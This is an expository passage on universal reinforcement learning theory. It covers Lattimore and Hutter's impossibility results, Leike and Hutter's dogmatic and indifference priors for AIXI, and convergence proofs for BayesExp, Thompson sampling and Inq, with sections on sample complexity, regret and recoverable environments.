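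Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite this theorem for the stronger claim that no deterministic policy, AIXI included, is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4. The original proof does not establish that figure. The gap of 1/4 arises only for a policy that has stopped making long runs. A policy that keeps making them could have a gap of little more than 1/8 in the first environment, so the proof as written covers only tolerances below 1/8. If we instead define a long run as one that carries a third of the weight, the gap is at least 1/6 in one environment or the other, and the argument covers every tolerance below 1/6. Reaching 1/4 for all deterministic policies would take a different construction. This limitation does not affect an AIXI that stops exploring as described above, because its gap is 1/2.

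Lattimore and Hutter implicitly restrict their result to deterministic policies by defining a policy as a function from histories to actions. The proof depends on this restriction. When a deterministic agent in the first environment begins a long run of playing down, it is already certain to finish, so its value at that step includes the run's full loss of reward. An agent that decides at random at each step whether to play down is never certain to finish a run, so its expected loss can shrink toward zero even though it repeatedly completes long runs. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that the impossibility does not extend to randomized agents with bounded horizons.

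Whether a policy can have the weak property depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that has it under geometric discounting. The policy explores in bursts that grow longer and rarer, so the bursts eventually outlast any fixed horizon, while the fraction of time the agent spends in them approaches zero.

If the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, this compromise is impossible. The weights from step $t$ onward sum to $1/t$, so half of the remaining weight falls from step $2t$ onward. Suppose that down gives a reward of 1/4 in the first environment, and that the second environment gives its reward of 1 only after an unbroken run of down from some step $t$ to step $2t$. An agent that starts exploring at step 1,000 would then have to continue until step 2,000. If it makes infinitely many such runs, its average shortfall in the first environment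 exceeds 1/64 infinitely often. If it eventually stops making them, it falls short by at least 1/8 at every late step in the second. So no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly asymptotically optimal for this discount function.

This is in tension with Hutter's positive result for ergodic Markov decision processes, where a growing horizon made the Bayes agent explore enough. In the class of all computable environments, when the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, any deterministic agent that explores enough loses too much reward by doing so.

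Another part of the theorem concerns computable policies under any discount function. Given a deterministic program that picks actions, we can write an environment that runs the same program and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the program picks. The program then gets 0 forever, although 1 is available at every step. This applies to any deterministic program that approximates AIXI, but not to AIXI itself, which no program can compute. Lattimore and Hutter are not much troubled by this result because, they argue, such an environment is about as complex as the agent itself and the world is generally not adversarial in this way. However, they note that an environment that is itself a learning agent could start an arms race in complexity.

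### The dogmatic prior

Orseau's theorem leaves room to defend AIXI, because the environment that defeats the agent depends on the agent's prior and might be far-fetched. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, rule out much of this defense. They start with any behavior, however bad, and construct a universal prior under which AIXI sticks to it, even in quite ordinary environments.

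Take any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts exactly as $\xi$ does for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ switches to a reward of 0 forever. A program can approximate $\xi$ from below and can compute $\pi$, so it can approximate $\nu$ from below too, and $\nu$ is already one of the hypotheses on AIXI's list. Now mix the two:

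$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The resulting prior is still a universal mixture because it gives every hypothesis positive weight, but it puts most of that weight on environments where the agent never receives reward again once it deviates from a particular policy.

While the agent follows $\pi$, both components assign the same probability to everything it sees. Their relative weights therefore stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$, whatever happens. Suppose the agent considers deviating at history $h$. The component $\nu$ contributes nothing to the value of deviating, and $\xi$ contributes at most its share of the weight, so

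$$\text{value of deviating}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\;<\;\varepsilon .$$

Following $\pi$ is worth at least $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ under both components. As long as this value exceeds $\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one.

For example, let $\varepsilon=0.01$ and suppose the prescribed policy earns 0.02, which the agent estimates correctly. The agent assigns a probability of just under 0.01 to the possibility that deviating is not punished forever. Even if deviating would then earn the maximum reward of 1, the agent values it at no more than 0.01. It therefore takes 0.02 at every step, although a different action would earn 1.0 in the actual environment. No observation contradicts the belief in hell, which still has about 99% of the weight after a million steps.

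The same change of prior that makes the agent lose 98% of the available reward forever does little harm to a predictor. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the new mixture gives every string at least 1/200 of the probability that the old one gave it. In Solomonoff's theorem, that raises the bound on the expected total squared error over the whole infinite sequence by $\tfrac12\ln200$, or about 2.6.

The problem can arise in ordinary environments. Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling any slot machine arm that pays something, or repeating any loop with nonzero expected reward in a Markov decision process. It can also make AIXI worse than chance at predicting bits. If the prescribed policy gets every third bit right and each correct guess earns 1, AIXI averages 1/3 per guess, while random guessing would average 1/2. In bit prediction, the problem disappears if the agent considers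 only the next reward, because threats about the future then can't deter it.

The construction also shows how much AIXI's initial value can depend on the machine. For every computable policy and every tolerance, there is a universal mixture for which AIXI's value from the first step is within that tolerance of the policy's value in every environment, including incomputable ones. This works because early rewards carry nearly all the weight and there are only finitely many short histories, so we can choose $\varepsilon$ below the estimated value on all of them. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the result holds for any policy, computable or not, because a finite table can hold all its actions.

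Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for agents with finite lifetimes. If the agent lives for $m$ steps and has two actions, 0 and 1, the prior comes from a universal machine that reads $m$ extra random bits at the start of its program and flips the agent's action at step $k$ whenever the $k$-th of these bits is 1. The environment receives a uniformly random action at every step, regardless of what the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected value under the resulting mixture, so the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

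### Pareto optimality and the intelligence score

AIXI still has some properties that hold under every prior, including Pareto optimality, which Hutter proved. However, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Suppose a challenger does better than policy $\pi$ in some environment. Then the two must choose different actions after some finite history $h'$. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for $\pi$, which produces the percepts of $h'$ and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one $\pi$ takes, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than the challenger, so the challenger does not dominate $\pi$. A program for the buddy environment needs to store only one finite history and one action, so it exists even if $\pi$ is incomputable. The same construction works for every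 policy and every challenger, so no policy dominates another. The buddy environment needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is also trivial for some much smaller classes of environments.

Another candidate is the Legg–Hutter intelligence score, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a formal measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It is the policy's expected discounted reward in each environment, averaged with the universal weights:

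$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu=V^\pi_\xi ,$$

with values taken from the first step. AIXI maximizes this quantity by definition, provided that the score and the agent use the same machine. (A maximal score is also the same thing as balanced Pareto optimality.)

AIXI can score badly when its prior and the score are based on different universal machines. Leike and Hutter show that giving AIXI a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy brings its score on a fixed scale arbitrarily close to the lowest that any policy can get. Changing the scale while keeping the agent can also give AIXI a low score. If $a$ is AIXI's first action, and the scale puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment in which $a$ leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, then AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Likewise, for any computable policy,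 even one that does nothing, there is a universal machine under which its score is nearly maximal.

These last two results are less damaging to AIXI than the dogmatic prior, because every deterministic agent has some first action, and one can bias a scale against any such agent in the same way. They do discredit the idea that the score measures intelligence independently of a choice someone has to make. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence until someone offers new arguments for its optimality.

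### Could a natural machine exclude bad priors?

An obvious objection is that nobody would use such a machine, since an ordinary programming language with nothing peculiar added would presumably not give 99% of the weight to a rule like "hell for anyone who deviates from this policy". This is plausible, but so far only an intuition. In his 2009 list of open problems, Hutter ranked the search for natural universal machines as the second most important and the hardest.

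One attempt to identify natural universal machines, by Markus Müller in 2010, counted a machine as more natural if other machines could simulate it with short programs. A stationary distribution over machines would have given each one a weight, but Müller found that no such distribution exists.

We could instead pick a reference machine and accept only machines that can simulate it, and that it can simulate, with short programs. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. It also does not exclude the dogmatic prior very well. By their count, the dogmatic machine needs only about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits to run the original one, which is about 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Running the dogmatic machine on the original one requires a description of the original machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, plus a constant, which need not be long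 if the policy is simple. The indifference prior does look unnatural by this test, since its machine needs $m$ extra bits for a lifetime of $m$ steps.

A proof that natural machines protect AIXI would first need a definition of "natural" that doesn't depend on an arbitrary reference. It would then have to show that, on every history AIXI can generate, hypotheses under which an untried action leads to high reward keep enough weight relative to those under which it is ruinous. The weight needed depends on the discounting and on the reward the agent already gets. If a machine gives equal weight to heaven and hell after a deviation, and we ignore all other hypotheses, deviating is worth 0.5. An agent getting 0.02 will then deviate, but one getting 0.6 won't, even if 1.0 is available. Since Orseau's theorem covers every prior, no choice of machine can make AIXI asymptotically optimal in all computable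 environments. Any guarantee would have to be weaker or cover fewer environments.

Another suggestion is to give the agent a training phase in which an operator overrides its choices. This would quickly correct the simplest dogmatic prior, because a single forced deviation that goes unpunished refutes the hypothesis $\nu$. But no amount of training would refute a slightly different hypothesis in which the punishment starts only after training ends. Safe training also would not reveal serious errors about actions that no sensible operator would force the agent to try, such as a high prior weight on hypotheses under which destroying the sun has wonderful consequences.

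We also can't rely on punishing the agent until it gives up its policy. It may deviate once its expected reward falls below $\varepsilon$, but if $\varepsilon$ is tiny, an occasional accidental reward could keep it following the policy. Telling the agent to ignore very small probabilities makes things worse, because hell has the large probability here and, with a small enough $\varepsilon$, the rule would discard the possibility that deviating is safe.

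Leike and Hutter attribute the failures to discounting as much as to the prior. A Bayesian agent that discounts future rewards has to start exploiting its knowledge early, when it knows little and depends heavily on its prior weights, and it then never collects the data that would correct them. Leike and Hutter propose keeping the prior and adding exploration that the agent would not choose by maximizing expected value alone.

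## Agents whose convergence is proved

Adding exploration of this kind makes a Bayesian agent asymptotically optimal if the agent explores at the right times and for long enough. This has been proved for BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq. Like AIXI, and unlike Kim and Lee's model-free agent AIQI, these agents plan with weighted hypotheses about the environment.

The simplest plan would be to explore until some step $t$ and then act as AIXI does. If $t$ is late enough, the forecasts are accurate enough for the agent to act nearly optimally. But an agent that doesn't know the true environment can't check whether $t$ is late enough, as Leike points out, and the environment might change after the exploration ends.

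Leike's thesis shows that an agent can be asymptotically optimal in general environments only if it explores infinitely often, for an entire effective horizon each time. For example, suppose an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.005 per step, or walk down a corridor 459 steps long that gives no reward. In one environment, the door at the end is always locked. In environment $k$, the door unlocks at step $k$ and stays unlocked, and the reward beyond it is 1 per step forever. The agent gets no information about the door until it reaches it.

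The steps after the walk carry about 1% of the discounted weight, so walking to an unlocked door is worth about 0.01, twice as much as staying. A failed walk rules out only the environments in which the door has already opened. If the agent stops making full-length walks, there is an environment in which the door opens later and the agent falls about 0.005 short of the optimal value at every step from then on. Smaller tolerances require longer corridors.

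Occasional random actions don't meet this condition. An agent that explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ explores infinitely often, but it explores at both $t$ and $t+1$ with probability $1/(t(t+1))$. These probabilities add up to 1, so we expect only one pair of consecutive exploratory steps over the agent's infinite life. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that rare opportunities also cause trouble. If something is visible only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent explores at those steps only twice on average. Making the exploration probability decay more slowly doesn't solve the problem, because some environments have even rarer opportunities.

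### BayesExp

BayesExp and Inq decide when to explore by asking how much the agent expects to learn. Suppose the agent has seen history $h$ and then collects further data $h'$. Its information gain is

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid hh')\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)},$$

which is zero if the data leave all the weights unchanged. In the A/B example, where B has a 5% chance of always paying 1 and otherwise pays 0, trying B has an expected gain of 0.286 bits and taking A has a gain of zero. Surprise alone doesn't count. If every hypothesis agrees that a coin is fair, each toss is unpredictable but teaches the agent nothing. Leike notes that an agent built to seek unpredictable percepts gets distracted by noise of this kind.

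Tor Lattimore defined BayesExp in his 2013 doctoral thesis. The agent uses a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ that falls toward zero. At step $t$ it computes the largest expected information gain of any policy over the effective horizon, which is the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. If that gain exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the most informative policy for all of those steps. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy and checks again.

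Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that its average shortfall over time tends to zero with probability 1. The theorem requires that the horizon never shrink as the agent ages and that $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grow more slowly than $t$. A suitable sequence $\varepsilon_t$ exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

The second condition comes from counting exploratory steps. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent's total expected information gain is at most that entropy. Each phase of exploration has an expected gain above the current tolerance, so the expected number of phases up to step $t$ is at most the entropy divided by $\varepsilon_t$. Each phase lasts at most $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, so the fraction of steps spent exploring tends to zero if $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$.

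For example, suppose the prior has an entropy of 50 bits and the tolerance has fallen to 0.01 after a billion steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, we expect at most 5,000 phases of at most 459 steps each, or about 0.2% of the time. (This is an average over the prior. In the true environment $\mu$ the bound can be larger by a factor of up to $1/w(\mu)$, which doesn't depend on $t$.)

When BayesExp is not exploring, no policy is expected to yield much information over the next horizon. The mixture's forecasts must therefore be nearly right for every policy, including those the agent has never followed, so the Bayes-optimal action is nearly the best one. The agent's value also drops just before each exploration phase, but this affects only about one more horizon of time steps per phase.

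In the A/B example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$, the tolerance first falls below 0.286 at step 13, and BayesExp starts to explore. The exploration phase lasts 13 steps, although trying B once is enough to learn whether its reward is 0 or 1. After that, every action is equally uninformative, but the algorithm has no rule that returns the agent to collecting reward before the phase ends.

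The entropy condition excludes AIXI's weights, $2^{-K(\nu)}$, which have infinite entropy because they fall off too slowly along the list of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues instead give Inq weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\delta)K(\nu)}$ for some small $\delta>0$, which have finite entropy and preserve dominance.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) proves finite-time sample-complexity bounds for a related agent that combines a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one. The bounds limit how often the agent is far from optimal in a very general class of history-based environments.

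### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores without computing information gain. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends it to general environments. The agent draws one environment $\rho$ at random, with probability equal to $\rho$'s current weight, and follows the optimal policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. Then it draws again using the updated weights.

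In the A/B example with $\gamma=0.9$ and the tolerance held at 0.01, each draw governs a block of 44 steps. With probability 95% the agent draws "B is bad" and takes A for the whole block. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards for A, so the weights don't change and the next draw has the same odds. The agent eventually draws "B is good", on average in the 20th block, and the chance that it hasn't done so after 90 blocks, or 3,960 steps, is about 1%.

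If B is good, the agent receives a reward of 1, the rival hypothesis drops to weight zero, and the agent takes B forever. The Bayes-optimal agent would have taken A forever. If B is bad, Thompson sampling loses more than it needs to, because it must act on "B is good" for the whole block and receives 44 zeros before it returns to A. Under the agent's prior, Thompson sampling has an expected value of about 0.478 at the first step, against 0.5 for always taking A, so the agent gives up some expected value to get the convergence guarantee.

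We can make this loss very small for the universal class. $\xi$ is itself one of the hypotheses on AIXI's list, and Leike and colleagues observe that we can give it a weight close to 1. The agent then draws $\xi$ most of the time and follows its optimal policy, which is AIXI's, so it departs from AIXI only on the remaining draws.

Those rare draws also let the agent overcome a dogmatic prior. If the dogmatic hypothesis has 99% of the weight, as in the earlier example, Thompson sampling still draws another hypothesis about once in a hundred blocks. The first time one of these draws leads the agent to deviate and it does not end up in hell, the dogmatic hypothesis is refuted.

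The theorem covers any countable class of environments that contains the true environment $\mu$. The expected gap $V^*_\mu-V^{\pi}_\mu$ tends to zero along the histories that Thompson sampling itself generates, with no condition on how fast the horizon grows. An earlier result by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun needed a finite class and strong assumptions about how the weights behave.

Leike's thesis explains informally why the method works by sorting the hypotheses according to what happens when the agent draws them:

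- Some have optimal policies that also do well in $\mu$, so drawing them does no harm.
- Some promise more reward than $\mu$ can give. When the agent follows their policies, the reward disappoints and they lose weight.
- Some promise too little. Drawing one may teach the agent nothing, but they lose weight when a draw of a better hypothesis brings more reward than they allow for.

The weight of $\mu$ never shrinks to zero, so the agent keeps drawing good hypotheses. This argument is easy to make rigorous if the environments are deterministic. But in a random environment, a low reward may be due to chance, and the actual proof uses a different argument.

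The proof starts from on-policy convergence, which means that the agent's forecasts for its own randomized policy become accurate. That policy includes the optimal policy of every hypothesis that keeps some weight. If a hypothesis keeps at least 5% of the weight, the agent draws it in two successive blocks with probability at least 1/400. The proof needs two blocks because a horizon that starts in the middle of one runs into the next. An error of 0.04 in the forecasts for that hypothesis's optimal policy would therefore mean an error of at least 0.0001 in the forecasts for the agent's own policy, which on-policy convergence eventually rules out.

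So with high probability, the drawn environment $\rho$ and the true one $\mu$ nearly agree about the value of each other's optimal policies. Write $\pi^*_\mu$ and $\pi^*_\rho$ for these policies. Then

$$V^*_\mu\;\approx\;V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho\;\le\;V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho\;\approx\;V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu .$$

The inequality holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. The chain implies that following $\pi^*_\rho$ in the true environment earns nearly the best possible value.

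Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, so "with high probability" can't be strengthened to "always from some step on". Leike and colleagues give an example in which a steady action gives a reward of 1/2 and a two-step detour gives nothing, but the detour may be unlocked at any future time and then lead to something better. The agent has to keep testing the detour. If the detour stays locked, the best action halfway through a test is to turn back, but the agent has committed to going on. Its gap at that moment is at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$, or 0.045 for $\gamma=0.9$, and with probability 1 this happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step would give strong asymptotic optimality under strong assumptions on the discount, but they don't prove it.

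Later papers sometimes misstate what has been proved about Thompson sampling. Both the 2019 paper on Inq and the 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues call it weakly asymptotically optimal. The 2016 paper proves convergence in mean, which neither implies nor follows from the weak form, and explicitly leaves the weak form open.

The agent also learns less than BayesExp does. It tests only policies that are optimal under some hypothesis, so it may never learn what happens after an action that is suboptimal under every hypothesis, but this does not hurt its ability to collect reward.

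### Inq

For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, the gap itself must tend to zero with probability 1. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter wrote that such an agent must eventually stop exploring, but a randomized agent such as Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) can instead keep exploring forever, with an exploration probability that tends to zero.

At every step, Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for $m$ steps that has the highest expected information gain at its starting point, and Inq considers expeditions that start now as well as those that would have started up to $m-1$ steps ago. Write $G_{m,k}$ for the expected gain, computed at the start, of the $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago. Inq takes that expedition's next action with probability

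$$\rho_{m,k}=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,G_{m,k}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant. With the remaining probability it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The caps keep the total at or below 1: there are $m$ possible starting points for each length $m$, and the sum of $1/(m(m+1))$ over all $m$ is 1.

Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to draw that same expedition three times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 46,656 even when each draw has the maximum probability of 1/36. Commitment would avoid the repeated draws, but it would bring back the drops in value that rule out strong optimality for deterministic policies.

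In the A/B example with $\eta=1$, trying B has an expected information gain of about 0.2 nats. Until Inq has tried B, it therefore has about a 20% chance at each step of drawing the one-step expedition that tries it.

Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments if the effective horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting. They do so mainly by showing that Inq's exploration must fade, and that this can happen only when Inq has nothing left to learn about its environment.

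Fix a length $m$, and let $G_t$ be the expected gain of the best $m$-step expedition that starts at step $t$. Inq begins it with probability $\rho_t$, which is the smaller of the cap and $\eta G_t$, and completes it with probability at least $\rho_t^m$. The information it expects to collect over these $m$ steps is therefore at least $\rho_t^m G_t$, which in turn is at least $\rho_t^{m+1}/\eta$. But the total information it can ever expect to collect is at most the entropy of the prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. Adding up over all steps gives

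$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_t\rho_t^{\,m+1}\right]\;\le\;\frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)} .$$

The factor $m$ appears because expeditions that start at neighboring steps overlap, and the factor $1/w(\mu)$ comes from dominance. The sum is finite with probability 1, so $\rho_t$ tends to zero for every length $m$. The total probability of exploring also tends to zero, because the caps make the combined probability of very long expeditions negligible, which leaves only finitely many lengths.

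The cap for a given length never changes, so $\rho_t$ can tend to zero only if $G_t$ does. Inq therefore differs from an agent that explores less simply because time has passed. If the expected information from some untried five-step plan stayed above a fixed positive amount, Inq's probability of carrying out the most informative five-step plan would also stay above a fixed positive level. Its total expected information gain would then grow without limit, which is impossible with a finite-entropy prior. So for each length, the expected information from every plan eventually becomes almost zero.

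If the agent expects to learn nothing from a plan, it already predicts the plan's results correctly. A plan's expected information gain is a weighted average, over all hypotheses, of how far each one's forecasts for the plan differ from the mixture's. The true environment contributes its current weight times its own difference from the mixture. With probability 1, that weight stays above some positive number, so if the average tends to zero, so does the difference. The mixture's forecasts therefore become accurate for every plan of length $m$, whether or not Inq ever carries it out.

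The last step of the proof is to choose $m$ so large that steps beyond $m$ carry very little discounted weight. Over those $m$ steps the forecasts are right for every policy, so the policy that is best under the mixture is nearly the best in the true environment. Since exploration has almost vanished, Inq follows that policy for $m$ steps in a row with probability close to 1.

The bound constrains time only very weakly because it contains $1/w(\mu)$, while Solomonoff's bound for prediction contains only the logarithm of that number. For an environment with a 100-bit description, $1/w(\mu)$ is at least about $10^{30}$.

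Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximate version of Inq in small grid worlds, where the agent searches for a cell that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They used the *AIXIjs* software, let the agents plan 6 steps ahead, and averaged the results over 50 runs. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling. They say this is likely because Thompson sampling often draws a world in which the reward lies beyond its planning range, and then moves at random. The runs show that the exploration rule is usable with a small set of hypotheses, but they don't test the theorem, because Inq itself is incomputable and no computable policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

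### The price of a long horizon

| Agent | Class of environments | Mode of convergence | Condition on the discount | Random policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | any countable class, finite-entropy prior | on time average, almost surely (weak) | horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than the agent's age | no |
| Thompson sampling | any countable class | in mean | none beyond a finite sum of weights | yes |
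| Inq | all computable environments, or a smaller class, with a finite-entropy prior | almost surely (strong) | bounded horizon | yes |

All three theorems apply under geometric discounting. If the reward at step $t$ has weight $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows roughly like $\sqrt t$, and the theorems for BayesExp and Thompson sampling still apply, but the one for Inq does not. If the weight is $1/t^2$, the horizon grows in proportion to $t$, and only the theorem for Thompson sampling applies.

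The proof that Inq is strongly optimal does not cover a growing horizon, because it shows that forecasts become accurate for each fixed number of steps ahead, while an agent with a growing horizon needs accurate forecasts further and further ahead. Suppose that at time $t$ the error in forecasts $k$ steps ahead is $k/t$ for $k$ up to $t$. For any fixed $k$ the error tends to zero, but an agent that always looks $t$ steps ahead always has an error of 1. Nobody has shown that Inq's errors behave this way. Cohen and colleagues only suspect that Inq would lose strong optimality with an unbounded horizon.

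They also "tenuously suspect" a broader conjecture, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. When they published it in 2019, they had neither a proof nor a counterexample and left the question for future work. The known impossibility theorem doesn't settle it because it covers only deterministic policies. If the conjecture is true, an agent with an unbounded horizon can still converge in mean, as Thompson sampling does, but in some environments its large errors will recur forever with positive probability.

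## What a guarantee in the limit leaves out

None of the theorems about BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq gives a time by which the agent acts well. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues point out in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that an agent's behavior in the first part of its life, however long, doesn't affect whether it is asymptotically optimal, so an asymptotically optimal agent can be arbitrarily lazy during that time. Yet with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, an agent at its first step gives 99% of the weight to rewards in the next 459 steps, and the theorems guarantee nothing about how well it acts in those steps.

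### The password problem

Solomonoff's theorem bounds a predictor's total error by the complexity of the source. No similar bound on learning time can hold for agents in all computable environments. Suppose the reward is 0 until the agent enters an $n$-bit password, and 1 at every step from then on. If we draw the password at random, even the best strategy, trying candidates without repeats, takes about $2^{n-1}$ attempts on average.

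A program for this environment contains the password and a little fixed code, so for most passwords its complexity is about $n$ bits. With $n=40$, the agent needs about $5.5\times10^{11}$ attempts on average, while the predictor's summed squared error for a source of the same complexity is at most about 14. Doubling $n$ to 80 raises the agent's average to $6\times10^{23}$ attempts and the predictor's bound to 28. At a million attempts per second, finding the 40-bit password takes about six days and finding the 80-bit one about 19 billion years.

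*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) makes the same point with a row of buttons, only one of which gives a reward. The number of wrong choices can grow like $2^{K(\mu)}$ for any general agent, while the bound for prediction grows like $K(\mu)$. The difference comes from how much information a mistake provides. On a deterministic source, each wrong guess gives the predictor at least one bit, out of a total of at most $K(\mu)$ bits. A wrong guess at a 40-bit password eliminates only one of about $10^{12}$ candidates, and the expected information gain from the first attempt is about $4\times10^{-11}$ bits.

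A preference for simplicity helps if the password is forty zeros, but fewer than one in a thousand 40-bit passwords can be described in 30 bits or fewer. Because passwords can have any length, no fixed number of steps is enough for the whole class.

A bound is possible when the class of environments is finite. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) describe an agent that starts with a list of $N$ arbitrary environments, one of which is the true one. When two environments on the list give sufficiently different predictions of a policy's reward, the agent follows that policy for one horizon and compares the actual reward with both predictions. It drops any environment whose total prediction error becomes too large. Once the remaining environments give similar predictions, the optimal policy for any of them is nearly optimal in the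 true one.

With high probability, this agent is ε-optimal in all but about

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. (Here $\varepsilon$ applies to the unscaled discounted reward, which can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$.) With 100 environments, $\gamma=0.9$ and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum, the formula gives 100,000 steps, and the constants left out are large. Lattimore and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, so the growth in proportion to $N$ is unavoidable. For prediction, the corresponding bound grows with $\log N$.

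The result extends to infinite classes that a finite number of environments can approximate to any given accuracy. For other infinite classes, there is in general no finite bound. Even where a bound exists, an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal, as it does under asymptotic optimality.

### Regret and recoverability

Regret does count such mistakes, because the comparison starts at the first step. As the heaven–hell pair showed, no agent can keep it sublinear in every environment, so Leike and colleagues restrict their theorem about regret to recoverable environments. Write $h_t$ for the history before step $t$ and $\pi^*_\mu$ for the optimal policy. The environment $\mu$ is recoverable if

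$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]\Big|\;\to\;0 .$$

Even the worst policy before step $t$ must therefore cost less and less as $t$ grows.

In such an environment, asymptotic optimality in mean gives sublinear regret if the discount meets the conditions stated earlier. Optimality in mean makes the agent's value nearly the best possible from its own histories. Recoverability makes the best possible value from those histories nearly as high as from any competitor's. From some step $t_0$ on, the agent's expected discounted reward therefore falls short of any competitor's by less than $\varepsilon$, and a lemma converts this into a bound on undiscounted regret. Write $R_m$ for the regret over the first $m$ steps and $H_m(\varepsilon)$ for the effective horizon at step $m$. The average regret per step then satisfies

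$$\frac{R_m}{m}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{t_0}{m}+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}.$$

The last two terms vanish as $m$ grows. If $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $t_0=10{,}000$, regret over a million steps is at most about 20,500, or 2% of the maximum reward. But the theorem gives no way to find $t_0$.

The conditions on the discount matter. If every other step has weight zero, for example, an agent can collect no reward at those steps and still count as optimal.

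Recoverability also requires more than a way back from a bad state. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step, another gives 0, and walking from the bad room to the good one takes ten steps without reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent in the bad room has 65% less value than one in the good room, whatever its age, so the environment is not recoverable even though the agent can always walk back. If the discount weights are instead $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows with age. The same ten steps then carry 0.5% of the remaining weight at age one million, and the environment is recoverable.

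Without recoverability, regret can grow linearly even for an agent that knows the environment and maximizes discounted reward. Suppose the agent's first action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 now and 0.5 at every later step, or 0 now and 0.55 at every later step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first option has a normalized discounted value of 0.55 and the second 0.495. The agent therefore chooses the first, and over a million steps it gets about 50,000 less total reward than it would have with the second.

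Many real situations fail the condition for the simpler reason that later performance cannot make up for some errors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives medical errors, car crashes and accidents with autonomous weapons as examples. The definition is based on the worst policy, so an environment fails the condition if any policy could cause such an accident, even if the agent we build never would.

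### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that asymptotic optimality can force an agent into disaster in such environments. Their result applies to agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They had already shown that Inq is one such agent if its horizon is bounded. The result assumes that the true environment is computable and that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, which is called the "No Heaven" assumption.

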